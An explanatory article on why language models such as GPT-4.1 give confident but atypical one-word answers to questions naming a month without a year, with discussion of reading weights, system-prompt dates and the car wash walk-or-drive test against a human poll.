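# Confident but atypical answers from language models to simple factual questions

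## What makes an answer confident, atypical or wrong

*Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, tests GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, on the question in its title, with the instruction to answer in a single word. The model gave "Yes" a probability of close to 100%. Most people would probably say "No", because they would take the question to be about the latest December, when Obama had been out of office for almost eight years.

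The answer "Yes" is odd but not plainly false, since it is true of all eight Decembers in Obama's presidency. To explain why it is odd, we have to distinguish how sure the model is, what people would say, and what is true. That requires knowing a little about where a model's probabilities come from.

### Where the probability comes from

A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary of tokens is fixed, typically at 50,000 to 200,000 of them according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers from other fields. Developers train the model on trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and at each position the model has to predict the token that comes next. It does the same with whatever text a user later supplies. For every token in the vocabulary it computes a raw score (a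 "logit"), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result.

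Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature $T = 1$, their probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. With the same scores, the leading token's probability rises to 86.9% at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 45.3% at $T = 2$. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so programs usually treat it as a special case and pick the token with the highest score.

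A modest gap between scores can produce near-certainty. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers and $T = 1$, the higher-scoring answer gets a probability of 98% when the gap is 3.9 and 99.9% when it is 6.9.

An answer is confident if the model puts nearly all its probability on it, or gives it in nearly every repeated run. These two tests mostly agree, but temperature can make them disagree. The 63.7% token in the toy case would turn up in about 87 runs out of 100 at $T = 0.5$, and in all of them at zero. Unanimous answers at a low temperature are therefore weak evidence of confidence, and checking the probabilities is better. Some services return these as logarithms, or logprobs. "Yes" is normally a single token, but a person's name may take several, and the probability of the whole name is the product of the probabilities at each step, so a name made of three tokens at 95% each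 has a probability of about 86%.

A model trained only to predict the next token continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Developers train it further on example replies, then reward replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. They now rely on this stage for much of their progress, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the International AI Safety Report. Post-training can shift probability from one answer to another without teaching the model any new facts, which is one reason two models with much the same knowledge may answer the same question differently.

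Whoever deploys a model can also place text, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's message. The system prompt matters a good deal for questions about time, because a model has no clock and people keep using it long after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end. OpenAI released GPT-5, for example, in August 2025 with a cutoff of September 30, 2024 (Barolo). Anthropic has used the system prompt of its Claude apps to supply the current date, among other things, but those prompts do not apply to the API, through which programmers send text straight to the model (Anthropic, *System prompts*). A question sent through the API with no added text may therefore reach the model without a date.

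The gap can produce plain errors. The system prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. Simon Willison reports on his blog that the model would deny this without that line. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026.

Many recent models also write reasoning text before they answer. Since each token depends on all the text before it, this reasoning can settle what a question means before the answer begins. Suppose the reasoning concludes in seven runs out of ten that the question is about any December, and in the other three that it is about the latest one. The final word of the answer might then have a probability close to 100% in every run, even though the runs disagree. For such a model, that probability mostly measures how well the word follows from the reasoning, and the disagreement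 shows only across repeated runs.

### Confidence, people and the world

Whether an answer is confident depends only on the model. An answer is atypical if most people, hearing the same question in the same words, would not give it, and wrong if it does not match the facts. The questions and probabilities in the table are invented. The entry for the Rome question is based on the assumption that most people would pick New York because of its cold winters, although Rome is about one degree of latitude farther north.

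| Question | Model's answer | Confident? | Atypical? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris", 99.9% | yes | no | no |
| Which is farther north, Rome or New York? | "New York", 99% | yes | no | yes |
| Which is farther north, Rome or New York? | "Rome", 99% | yes | yes | no |
| How many legs does a spider have? | "Six", 99% | yes | yes | yes |
| Name a fruit. | "Quince", 1% | no | yes | no |

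The "Rome" row shows why "atypical" should not be taken to mean "mistaken". A model trained on more geography than its users have read should answer differently from most of them here, and a developer who trained it to match the majority would make it worse.

A low probability, such as that of "quince", need not mean ignorance either. The question has many good answers, and the model has to divide its probability among them. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which each of $N$ equally good answers gets a probability of $1/N$, however well the model knows them all. Naming an odd fruit once in a hundred runs is also different from giving an odd answer in every run, as the model does with the Obama question.

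The table has no row for that question because the last column cannot be filled in. "Yes" is correct for December 2016 but wrong for December 2024, so the answer cannot be classed as right or wrong until the year is specified.

### How a choice between readings becomes a probability

A reading is one way of filling in what a question leaves unsaid. If the readings exclude one another and together cover everything the question could mean, the rules of probability give

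$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{\text{readings}} P(\text{reading} \mid \text{question}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{reading, question})$$

The first factor is the weight given to a reading, and the second is the probability of the answer under that reading. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) use an average of this form in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. They take a question such as "Who is the president of this country?", have a model generate clarifications (for example, "This country" refers to the US), collect an answer under each one, and average the results.

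Now take the Obama question with two readings and some illustrative numbers, which nobody has measured. Let "any December ever" have a weight of 0.98 and "the latest December" a weight of 0.02. Suppose also that the model has its facts in order, so that it answers "Yes" with certainty under "any December ever" and "No" with certainty under "the latest December". Then

$$P(\text{yes}) = 0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 0 = 0.98$$

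The model gives 98% to "Yes" although it makes no factual error under either reading of the question. Its answer is odd only because of the weights it gives the two readings. If those weights were swapped, the model would give 98% to "No" with the same knowledge.

The same 98% could come about in quite another way. Imagine a model that takes the question to be about the latest December every time, and has the facts wrong, with a probability of 0.98 that Obama was still in office:

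$$P(\text{yes}) = 1 \times 0.98 = 0.98$$

The one-word answer and its probability are not enough to distinguish these two models, but adding the year to the question is. The model with unusual weights would answer "No" to a question about December 2024, while the misinformed model would still answer "Yes". Hou and colleagues base their method on this contrast. They take disagreement between the answers to different clarifications as a sign of an ambiguous question, and uncertainty that remains after clarification as a sign of missing knowledge, though they admit the second link is only rough. Missing knowledge is an implausible explanation for the Obama question, because the end of his presidency is among the best documented facts in any recent collection of web text.

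Hou and colleagues *define* their prediction as the average over clarifications, but a model given the bare question may not produce the same number. The formula also doesn't imply that the model first picks a reading internally and then looks up the answer. Researchers can observe the probability of "Yes" for the bare question and for each clarified version, but they have to infer the weights from these probabilities, sometimes unreliably.

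Different readings of a question can share an answer. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the tallest building in the world, which may be the same building whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. The same is true of the Obama question. A commenter on the LessWrong post had taken the title to mean December 2016, Obama's last full month in office, and expected a quibble about whether a president whose successor has already been elected is still "serving". The answer under that reading is also "Yes", so a 98% "Yes" does not show that the model treats the question as being about any December at all. It shows at most that the model gives little weight to readings whose answer is "No".

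A model can also miss one of a question's possible readings. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model with only the 2016 film in its training data will confidently answer "Johansson" without needing clarification, because the question has only one answer in that data. The paper defines a question's world ambiguity as the number of correct answers it has, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers that a given model can produce. On a set of ambiguous questions, larger and more capable models generally covered more of the correct answers, but even the strongest fell well short of covering them all.

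This explanation does not easily apply to the Obama question, since a model that can answer for both 2016 and 2024 is not missing a reading. Here it matters how likely each reading is, which a count of readings leaves out. Nahum and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whose face is on the ten-dollar bill. Canada and Australia also have ten-dollar notes, but the American reading is usually the most likely, so a method that treats all three alike overstates how ambiguous the question is.

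The formula also applies to people, who give the readings their own weights. Someone who hears "in December" with no year presumably gives most of the weight to the most recent December. This suggests a more precise account of why the answer "Yes" is atypical. The model and people may agree on every fact, and on the right answer under every reading, but still give opposite answers because they weight the readings differently. In that case, correcting the model's facts would not change its answer.

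There is some evidence that models often put nearly all the weight on one reading of a question, even when the question is ambiguous. Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 questions with one correct answer each, then removed a key piece of information from each question until human checkers agreed that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. They gave these questions to five models, including GPT-4.1. The models almost never asked for clarification and instead picked an interpretation and answered. The usual measures of uncertainty were lower on these questions than on ordinary questions that the models got wrong.

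The parallel with the Obama question is imperfect, though. Goloburda and colleagues stripped down their questions until no reading stood out, so any confident answer was a mistake. "In December" does have a default reading for most people, and a model that put 98% on "No" would be just as confident without seeming odd. Goloburda and colleagues also left out reasoning models.

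## Questions that name a month but no year

The Obama question is one of four that open *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*. Jan Betley, who wrote the post, asked the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 all four and reports the most probable answer to each. He says the probabilities were usually close to 100% but doesn't list them individually.

| Question | GPT-4.1's answer | What holds for the latest such month, as of 2025 |
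|---|---|---|
| Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December? | "Yes" | No |
| Were any mammoths still alive in December? | "Yes" | No, the last ones died about 4,000 years ago |
| Who ruled Germany on the 7th of December? | "Adolf Hitler" | Olaf Scholz was chancellor |
| What was the social status of the Black population in Alabama in June? | "Enslaved" | No single word fits, but slavery ended in 1865 |

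Each prompt also told the model to reply with a single word or, for Germany, with the name only. Betley says he did not cherry-pick the questions, except the German one "a bit". He says any month works, and so does replacing Obama with George Washington.

The Washington result shows that GPT-4.1 is not simply answering as if the year were around 2012, which one might suspect because much web text dates from Obama's presidency. If it were, it should say "No" about Washington, who left office in 1797.

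A more natural guess is that GPT-4.1 takes these questions to be about the named month in any year. That fits the answers about Obama, Washington and the mammoths. It can't explain the other two answers, though. "Who ruled Germany?" has many true answers if any year counts, and the model still has to choose one. The Alabama answer is also hard to explain as a choice of the most common case, because Alabama has had about 45 Junes as a state with slavery and some 160 without it.

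The period described in the answers also varies. When Betley asked the Alabama question again and allowed a full sentence, the sample answers from GPT-4.1 described segregation and the Jim Crow laws, which came after slavery had ended. Two of the three samples include the phrase "during the era of segregation", so a reader can tell which period is meant. According to the third, Black people in Alabama "historically" faced discrimination "in June". Betley objects in the comments that this wording suggests there is something special about Junes, and adds that no guess about what the user meant would make it a good answer.

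### Other dates and other models

Betley also varied the day in the German question. GPT-4.1 gave "yes" 100% when asked whether the people ruling Germany on the 7th of December were Nazis, but only 20% for the 12th of December. The Nazis held power on both dates every year from 1933 to 1944, so a model that took the question to be about any year should say "yes" to both. Betley points out that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. He thinks the model probably guesses that the user means 1941 and forgot to say so, though he allows that it could be just pattern-matching.

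The 20% figure matters as much as the 100% because it shows that GPT-4.1 does not treat every undated December in the same odd way. In the 20% case, the model put most of its probability on something other than "yes", presumably on "no", which is what most people would say.

GPT-5, OpenAI's next main model, showed yet another pattern. At its minimal reasoning setting, it gave "yes" a probability of about 50% on both the 7th and the 12th, and much less on the 4th. Betley tested only these three days. Pearl Harbor does not explain why the 7th and the 12th had similar probabilities, and an answer at 50% is not confident.

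Betley saw the general behavior in GPT-4o, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude and Gemini. His impression is that GPT-4o, the oldest of the three OpenAI models, usually guesses as a person would, GPT-4.1 does so less often, and GPT-5 less often still. But GPT-5 was also much more likely to reply "Unclear" or "Year?". These replies count as atypical because most people would not give them, but they are quite different from a flat "Yes". Betley agrees with a commenter that such a reply is the best possible one under a one-word limit. Some of the apparent drop in human-like answers could therefore be a shift towards better ones, but we can't tell how much without counts for each kind of reply.

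Betley prints some of the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, produced on the mammoth question. Near the start are two possible readings, any December or a particular one, and a remark that the phrasing leans towards a specific year. The reasoning then drops the specific-year reading and settles on whether the species "generally overlapped with December", and the final answer is "Yes". When Betley asked if the model was sure, Gemini defended its answer as the most direct reading and offered one alternative, that he might mean the final December before mammoths went extinct.

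Betley finds this alternative illogical, and he has a point, because if mammoths died out after a certain December, they must have been alive that December. The most recent December, which a person would think of first, does not appear in the text he prints. That text is probably a summary of the model's reasoning, so the full reasoning may have covered more possibilities.

Betley also asked a model for a photo-like picture of the social status of Black people "in June", once for Louisiana and once for Michigan, and told it not to search the web or ask for clarification. He suggests from the results that models may "somewhat assume" a date around 1950 for Louisiana but not for Michigan. If so, the model would be inferring the year from the place name, much as it may infer one from the 7th of December when asked about Germany. Two pictures are very weak evidence for this, and he offers the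 comparison only as an example of how an unstated date might produce unintended bias.

The rest of the post needs similar caution. Betley calls it "relatively low-effort" and says he ran few systematic evaluations. He gives no table of runs by model, month and wording. He also reports no data on how people answer the same questions, so his claim that they would answer differently is a judgement, though a very plausible one for mammoths. Finally, he does not report results for the same questions with the year added, which would help show whether a model interpreted the question unusually or got a fact wrong.

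### Why people think of the latest December

Linguists call an expression deictic if its reference depends on the situation of the person using it. "Yesterday" and "last month" are deictic because they refer to different times when used on different days. "December" on its own, by contrast, names a recurring month and leaves the year open. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models order events in stories, accordingly classifies month names without a year as "partial anchors", along with weekdays and clock times, and counts deictic phrases separately.

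When a question names a month but no year, the listener has to supply the year, and the verb's tense helps. A past-tense question in English is normally about a particular time that both people can identify. Someone who asks "Did you lock the door?" wants to know about one occasion, not whether you have ever locked it. To ask about any time at all, English speakers usually add "ever", as in "Was Obama ever president in December?" Without that word, the listener looks for one particular past December, and the most recent is the easiest to identify. A speaker who meant December 2011 would expect to have to name the year.

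One of the commenters on Betley's post illustrates this with three questions. "What are we doing in December?" is about this year, "What are we doing in January?" is about next year, and "What did we do in December?" is about last year. The listener picks the nearest matching month in the direction the tense indicates. Another commenter imagines answering questions about a fictional world from its newspaper cuttings, its fourteen-month calendar and the current date. He says he would make many mistakes but would know that a question about who was king "in nontis" meant the last nontis. If he is right, following the convention takes very little knowledge of the world beyond how people use calendars.

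This account is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how people resolve Betley's questions. The closest measurements concern news writing. In *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications*, Yasuda and Ishihara (2026) examined 97 Japanese newspaper articles and found 303 incomplete time expressions, such as "the 21st", "March" or "last month". They judged that 256 of these were of types that readers can normally complete using the publication date and nearby text. Only three of the 256 depended instead on a reference time introduced earlier in the article. This ratio somewhat overstates how consistently the convention holds, because the researchers had already excluded types such as "that day", which usually need more context.

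Yasuda and Ishihara then wrote rules to fill the gaps automatically. For a month without a year, the program starts from the year of publication. If the expression also gives a day, and the resulting date falls well before publication, the program checks the words that follow and moves the date to the next year if it finds a phrase such as "planned" or "expected". The wording around the date helps determine the year, as the verb tense does in the commenter's three questions.

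Language models can follow this convention too. Yasuda and Ishihara gave GPT-4o the articles with their publication dates and marked the expressions to fill in. It filled in about 99% of the 241 expressions correctly, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, got all of them right. On a second set of more varied online articles, the two models scored about 98% and 97%. According to Betley, GPT-4o also usually answers the month questions as a person would, so we can't conclude from its score that GPT-4.1 would do as well.

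There is some evidence from more closely related models. *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models adjust their similarity ratings for times and events when the point of view is somebody's "now". All four models, including GPT-4.1-mini, did so when comparing a time with an event, at least for events within 50 years. This family of models therefore has some ability to reason from a present moment. Betley's questions test whether a model does so unprompted.

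The human convention also has exceptions. Two examples from the comments are "Who attacked America on September 11th?" and a question about who tried to burn the Houses of Parliament on the 5th of November. Hardly anyone would take the first to be about last September, although it is in the past tense and names no year. The date has become the name of an event, which the rest of the question also describes. People seem to assume the latest occurrence only if nothing in the question indicates a different one.

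These examples make GPT-4.1's answer about the 7th of December seem less strange, since an American who hears that date may well think of 1941. But "Who ruled Germany on the 7th of December?" mentions neither Pearl Harbor nor the war, whereas the September 11th question mentions an attack on America. The commenter who gave the examples did not think they fully explained Betley's results. They also don't explain the mammoth result, because mammoths aren't associated with December of any particular year.

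The commenter who took Betley's title to mean December 2016 is a more awkward exception, because that title is the Obama question itself. The word "still" may explain the commenter's reading. Asking whether somebody is still doing something suggests that they did it before and that it was due to end, and Obama's term was due to end in January 2017. That would be a reason to ask about December 2016, but it is hard to see why anyone would ask about December 2024.

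This reaction comes from one person reading a title, who wasn't asked to answer it. But it is a real first reading, and Betley offers no other. It would be unwise to assume that nearly everybody would say "No" about Obama. Assuming agreement is safer for the mammoth question, because it has no comparable date and the answer is the same for every December in recorded memory.

### The failed replications on claude.ai

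Several commenters tried the questions on Claude. One reported that he could not reproduce any of the results with Claude Sonnet 4 on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, and linked to his conversations. He discounted one conversation because he had forgotten to turn off web search.

Another commenter asked the same model the Alabama question, requesting a one-sentence answer without a web search. Claude replied that it had no specific information about changes in June 2025 because its knowledge ended in January of that year. It took "June" to mean the latest June, as Betley says people would, but few people would give that answer. Someone who had missed six months of news would still know roughly how things stood in Alabama. A third commenter asked Claude "What happened in May?" and then "What happened last May?" and got practically the same text both times, so adding "last" seems to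 have made little difference in that case.

A reply, evidently from Betley, says that only some of the questions replicate in Claude models. It adds that claude.ai puts a very long system prompt before the conversation, while he had used the raw model without one, and it links to screenshots from Claude Opus and Sonnet. A separate comment notes that this system prompt includes the date, which "would obviously affect answers on these queries".

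Giving a model the date could change its answer by telling it a fact it lacks or by making it more likely to consider the present. The first explanation seems unlikely here. If a 2025 model with no date assumes that the year is the last one its training data covered, 2023 or 2024, the most recent December is still several years after Obama left office. For the question about mammoths, even an error of a thousand years would make no difference. So if the date changes these answers, it must do so by giving more weight to the reading in which the present matters.

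Language models encode a rough estimate of the current year even when the prompt doesn't give the current date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this estimate in two ways. First, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". They took the first year for which the past tense was less probable as the model's implied current year. In 13 models without post-training, this year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. Second, they had the model state the current year.

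They then tested whether a system prompt giving a different year would change both the year a model stated and the year its verb tense implied. OLMo2-1B, a small open model they had trained to use such a prompt, stated the new year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verb tense matched the new year for only 1.7%. Larger models did better in some cases, but across the Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.5 families, verb tense matched the system prompt for at most 53.3% of target years.

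Van Adrichem and colleagues' result gives reason not to assume that a date in the system prompt affects everything a model does with time. However, they did not ask any month questions, and a shift of centuries is a harsher test than a line with today's date. The rest of Claude's long system prompt, or ordinary variation between runs, may explain the failed replications as much as the date does. Running the same Claude model through the API with and without a line giving the date would settle this, but nobody in the thread reports having done so.

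### Do other extinct animals get the same answer?

The mammoth question spread further than the others. Scott Alexander included it in *Links For October 2025* (2025), a collection on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and wrote that chatbots seem to lack "the natural human assumption that you meant last December". He found this odd because chatbots usually handle the many unstated assumptions in conversation very well.

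His remark prompted a follow-up post on LessWrong, whose author reasoned that if a chatbot answers "Yes" about mammoths because they were alive in some December, it should answer "Yes" about every extinct animal. The author asked ChatGPT about nine others, including Steller's sea cows, steppe bison, Neanderthals and brachiosaurs, and got "No" each time. The results were the same with March in place of December.

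The exact wording of these controls is unclear. The author describes them as questions about whether the animals were alive "last December", and a note says only that the prompts began with "Answer succinctly". If the prompts themselves said "last December", the comparison is worthless, because that phrase specifies a reading that "in December" leaves open. A model could consistently answer "Yes" to Betley's question and "No" to the control. The author may have been paraphrasing, since he or she later treats the controls as parallel to a question without the word "last", but nothing in the post confirms this.

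That later question is the better control. When asked whether "mainland mammoths" were still alive in December, without the word "last", ChatGPT said "No". Mainland mammoths lived through many Decembers, so if ChatGPT had taken the question to mean any December, it should still have said "Yes". The author attributes the difference to the many news stories about mammoths that survived late on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia. But the word "mainland" also suggests a contrast with animals that survived elsewhere. This shifts the question towards when each population died out, which could by itself lead a model to answer "No".

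The follow-up post also shows that the effect doesn't require the one-word limit. Without it, ChatGPT still said "Yes" and explained that December was part of the mammoths' natural environment. A slangier version of the question got a reply about December in "recent human history", meaning the last few thousand years.

It is hard to say which model gave these answers. The author worked in private browser windows, where ChatGPT might use either GPT-4 or GPT-5, and identified the model by asking the chatbot. He attributes the examples to GPT-4 unless stated otherwise, but he did not ask every time and admits that a few answers may have come from the other model. Asking is also unreliable, since models often misreport their own version.

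He also says that GPT-5 correctly answered all but one of the questions that GPT-4 had failed, whereas Betley found GPT-5 less likely than its predecessors to give a human answer. The two reports need not conflict, because Betley used the minimal reasoning setting and ChatGPT may have allowed more reasoning. A claim that GPT-5 answers a question correctly therefore means little without the settings.

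So the controls are evidence against the idea that chatbots always answer as if the question meant any December in history, though that evidence comes mostly from a single question about mainland mammoths. They provide little evidence about GPT-4.1, because nobody has reported asking that model about sea cows or steppe bison with Betley's exact wording. On presidents, at least, its answers did generalize from Obama to Washington.

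### Research on questions with an unstated date

Researchers have studied undated questions for some years, but rarely those that name a month without a year. *Detecting Temporal Ambiguity in Questions* (2024) describes a set of 8,162 questions from earlier collections, which the researchers labelled by hand. They counted a question as temporally ambiguous if they could find at least two different answers from different times, and 3,879 met this test. One of their examples is "Who was a Governor of India?"

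The test requires a window of years to search, and for most sources the researchers chose 2000 to 2024. Under this test, Betley's Obama question is ambiguous because its answer changes within the window. The answer to the mammoth question is "No" for every December in the window, so that question is unambiguous and GPT-4.1's "Yes" would be an ordinary error. Reading the question as asking about any December could justify "Yes" only if the window went back thousands of years, and people apparently never extend it that far. The labels don't record which of several answers people would give first, so they can't serve as a human baseline.

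In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 questions about past news that ended with a year, such as "in 2019?", and deleted the year. Without the year, six models gave wrong answers to between 40% and 49% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 23.0%.

Such losses are to be expected, because a question without its year may have several correct answers and the scoring accepts only the one for the original year. A model that reasonably took the question to be about the present would lose the point. Wallat and colleagues say that a model should ideally list all the valid answers or ask what the user means, but they suspect that in practice it picks one, probably the most common. They did not check which period the wrong answers belonged to, which would be useful to know for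 the month questions.

They also give an example in which changing the year does not change the answer. Asked who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, the small model Mistral-7B correctly says Nawaz Sharif, but it gives the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010. This complicates the check of adding a year to the question, because a model that gives the same answer for different years may lack the facts or may give too little weight to the date. GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model and probably does not have this problem with American presidents.

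Models also answer less accurately when a question gives a date relative to the present. When Wallat and colleagues replaced a year with a phrase like "5 years ago", the six models lost between 28% and 50% of their correct answers. The researchers had calculated the phrase from the year that each model gave as the current one, and had confirmed that the models could work out what year "5 years ago" was. On *TRAVELER* (2025), a benchmark that gives the model a list of events and asks questions about them, performance dropped by 26% when questions used references relative to the moment of speaking instead of explicit dates. Poor recall of facts can't explain that drop, because the events are in the prompt.

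Yet "5 years ago" at least makes clear that the date is counted from the present. "In December" without a year does not, and the benchmarks mostly don't test it. Wallat and colleagues remove the whole date, and *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025), which tests models on facts with start and end dates, uses months only with a year, as in "November 1998". There is also no known rerun of Betley's questions on models released in 2026, so the documented answers all come from models that their developers have since replaced.

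## Comparing a model's answers with what people say

We have no poll on the month questions, so we can only guess how people would answer them, and such guesses can be inaccurate. A good example is a question about a car wash that spread on social media in February 2026. It asks for advice rather than a fact, but thousands of people have answered nearly the same version of it as the models.

A human baseline is the measured distribution of people's answers to the question the model was asked. For a fair comparison, people and models need the same wording and answer options. People who can reply "it depends" will produce a different distribution from people who must choose between two answers.

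Random error shrinks as the number of respondents grows. If 70% of 100 respondents give an answer, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 respondents it is about 0.9 points. But a larger sample doesn't correct for unrepresentative respondents. A survey of 10,000 people who rush through the questions gives a precise estimate of how such people answer, which may differ from how people in general answer.

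### The car wash question

A user who wants to wash a car asks, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The sensible answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

Opper, a company that sells access to models from many developers, then tested the question on 53 of them. According to Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, the models had no system prompt and had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a reasoning field. In a single run, 42 models chose "walk" and 11 chose "drive". The raw file Opper published for this run has only 52 entries because it omits Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 that chose "drive".

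Opper also ran every model ten times. For these runs, Opper's raw file matches the article. In both, 33 models never said "drive", five always did, and 15 sometimes did. These 53 entries cover 52 models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro appears twice, once through a European access point.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o both answered "walk" ten times out of ten. Betley had found GPT-4o's answers to the month questions fairly human-like, so a model can give typical answers to one kind of question and not to another.

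Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse" with ten runs, since only five of the 11 models that had passed the single run were right every time. But the overall share of "drive" answers was almost the same, at 21% in the single run (11 of 53) and 20% in the ten runs (106 of 530). A model that alternates between two answers will sometimes pass a single test by luck. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, answered "drive" in the single run and then "walk" ten times in a row.

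For the human baseline, the polling platform Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same question and the same two options, and 71.5% said "drive". Wunderlich had expected far more, and the article opens with the claim that any human "instinctively knows" the answer. "Walk" is still atypical, because most people didn't choose it, but it isn't bizarre, since about 2,850 people did.

It is less clear how far to trust the 71.5%, since Wunderlich does not say who the respondents were or how Rapidata recruited them. Some may have pressed a button at random. If one in five did, about 77% of the others chose "drive". Random pressing would explain all the "walk" answers only if 57% of the respondents did it, which seems too many. Some people may have imagined walking over to see if there was a queue. Several models gave similar reasons, including Claude Opus 4.1, which suggested walking there first "to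 assess or pay".

The conditions also differed in that the models had to write out their reasoning, while the people had, in Wunderlich's words, "two buttons and no time to think".

### How much ten runs can establish

Ten identical answers look like certainty, but they are compatible with a good deal of variation. If a model gives an answer with a true rate of $p$, it will give that answer in all of $n$ independent runs with probability $p^n$. The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the rate at which this would happen only 2.5% of the time:

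$$p^{10} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69$$

A model that answered "walk" ten times out of ten might still give "drive" in up to 31% of runs. Twenty identical answers raise the lower bound on the share of "walk" answers from 69% to 83%, and a hundred raise it to 96%. Showing that a model gives an answer at least 99% of the time takes almost 370 identical answers.

The same method gives an interval for each of the mixed results in Opper's file.

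| "Drive" answers out of 10 | Models | 95% interval for the true rate of "drive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 0–31% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.3–45% |
| 2 | 3 | 3–56% |
| 4 | 3 | 12–74% |
| 5 | 1 | 19–81% |
| 6 | 1 | 26–88% |
| 7 | 1 | 35–93% |
| 8 | 2 | 44–97% |
| 10 | 5 | 69–100% |

Wunderlich concludes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models. The number should be 46 by the article's own tallies, because seven models said "drive" in at least eight of their ten runs, which is above the human rate of 71.5%. Neither count allows for chance. For 40 of the models, the whole interval lies below 71.5%, so these models almost certainly say "drive" less often than people do. The intervals for the other 13 all include 71.5%, though only barely for the five models that said "drive" every time. Ten runs per model are therefore enough to show that most of these models do worse than people on this question,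 but not that any particular model does better.

These intervals assume that the runs are independent. Opper left every model on its provider's default settings, and Mistral Large produced the same two sentences of reasoning in all ten runs. If a low sampling temperature caused this, the ten runs provide little more information than a single run would.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question with the car wash 100 meters away and got no "drive" answers in 20 runs without a system prompt. This matches Opper's earlier result of none in ten runs with the same model.

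### Spread across people and spread across runs

Wunderlich also remarks that GPT-5, with seven "drive" answers out of ten, was about as reliable as the average human. This compares the share of one model's runs with the share of people (71.5%) who said "drive". The 71.5% doesn't mean that each person would say "drive" in seven out of ten attempts, and most people would presumably give the same answer each time. Repeated runs of one model are more like one person answering repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts, and the closest thing to a crowd is a collection of different models.

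Opper's raw data make it possible to separate the two kinds of spread. Two people picked at random from the Rapidata poll would agree 59% of the time:

$$0.715^2 + 0.285^2 \approx 0.59$$

Two runs of the same model agree 89% of the time on average, and two runs of different models agree 68% of the time, so each model's answers are much more uniform than people's. As a group, the models are only a little more uniform than people, with 80% of their answers on one side compared with 71.5% for people, though the majorities are on opposite sides. The comparison is rough because many of the models come from the same few developers and nobody chose them as a representative sample.

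Psychologists found this uniformity when they tested GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat-era model, as a substitute for human participants. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, asked it political, economic and moral questions on which people differ. Its answers to some of these questions hardly varied from run to run.

Whether uniform answers are a fault depends on what the model is for. If a model is simulating a group of survey respondents, its answers should vary about as much as theirs. But a model giving advice about a car wash should answer "drive" every time, even though not everyone does. A narrower range of answers than people give is a fault only if the variation among people reflects real differences of opinion or circumstance. In the car wash poll, much of that variation probably reflects inattention.

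### Giving the usual answer for the wrong reason

A model can also match the human majority by accident. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small Google model, is one of the five that said "drive" every time, but the reasons it gave were mostly about convenience, including that driving would help keep the car clean. Sonar Pro sometimes justified "drive" by citing the energy needed to produce a walker's food.

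Li and colleagues designed their study around this problem. A model may correctly answer "drive" because the car must be at the car wash, or because it always favors driving. If the user is going there only to buy a gift card, a model that takes the errand into account should answer "walk", while one that always favors driving will still answer "drive".

The researchers therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions. In one version of each pair an unstated requirement rules out the obvious choice, and in the other a small edit removes the requirement, for example by turning a couch that someone has to move into a lamp. They define a model's selectivity as

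$$S = p_A - p_R$$

where $p_A$ is the rate at which it chooses the more demanding option when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ is the rate when it doesn't. A model that ignores the requirement scores 0, whichever option it prefers, and a perfect one scores 1.

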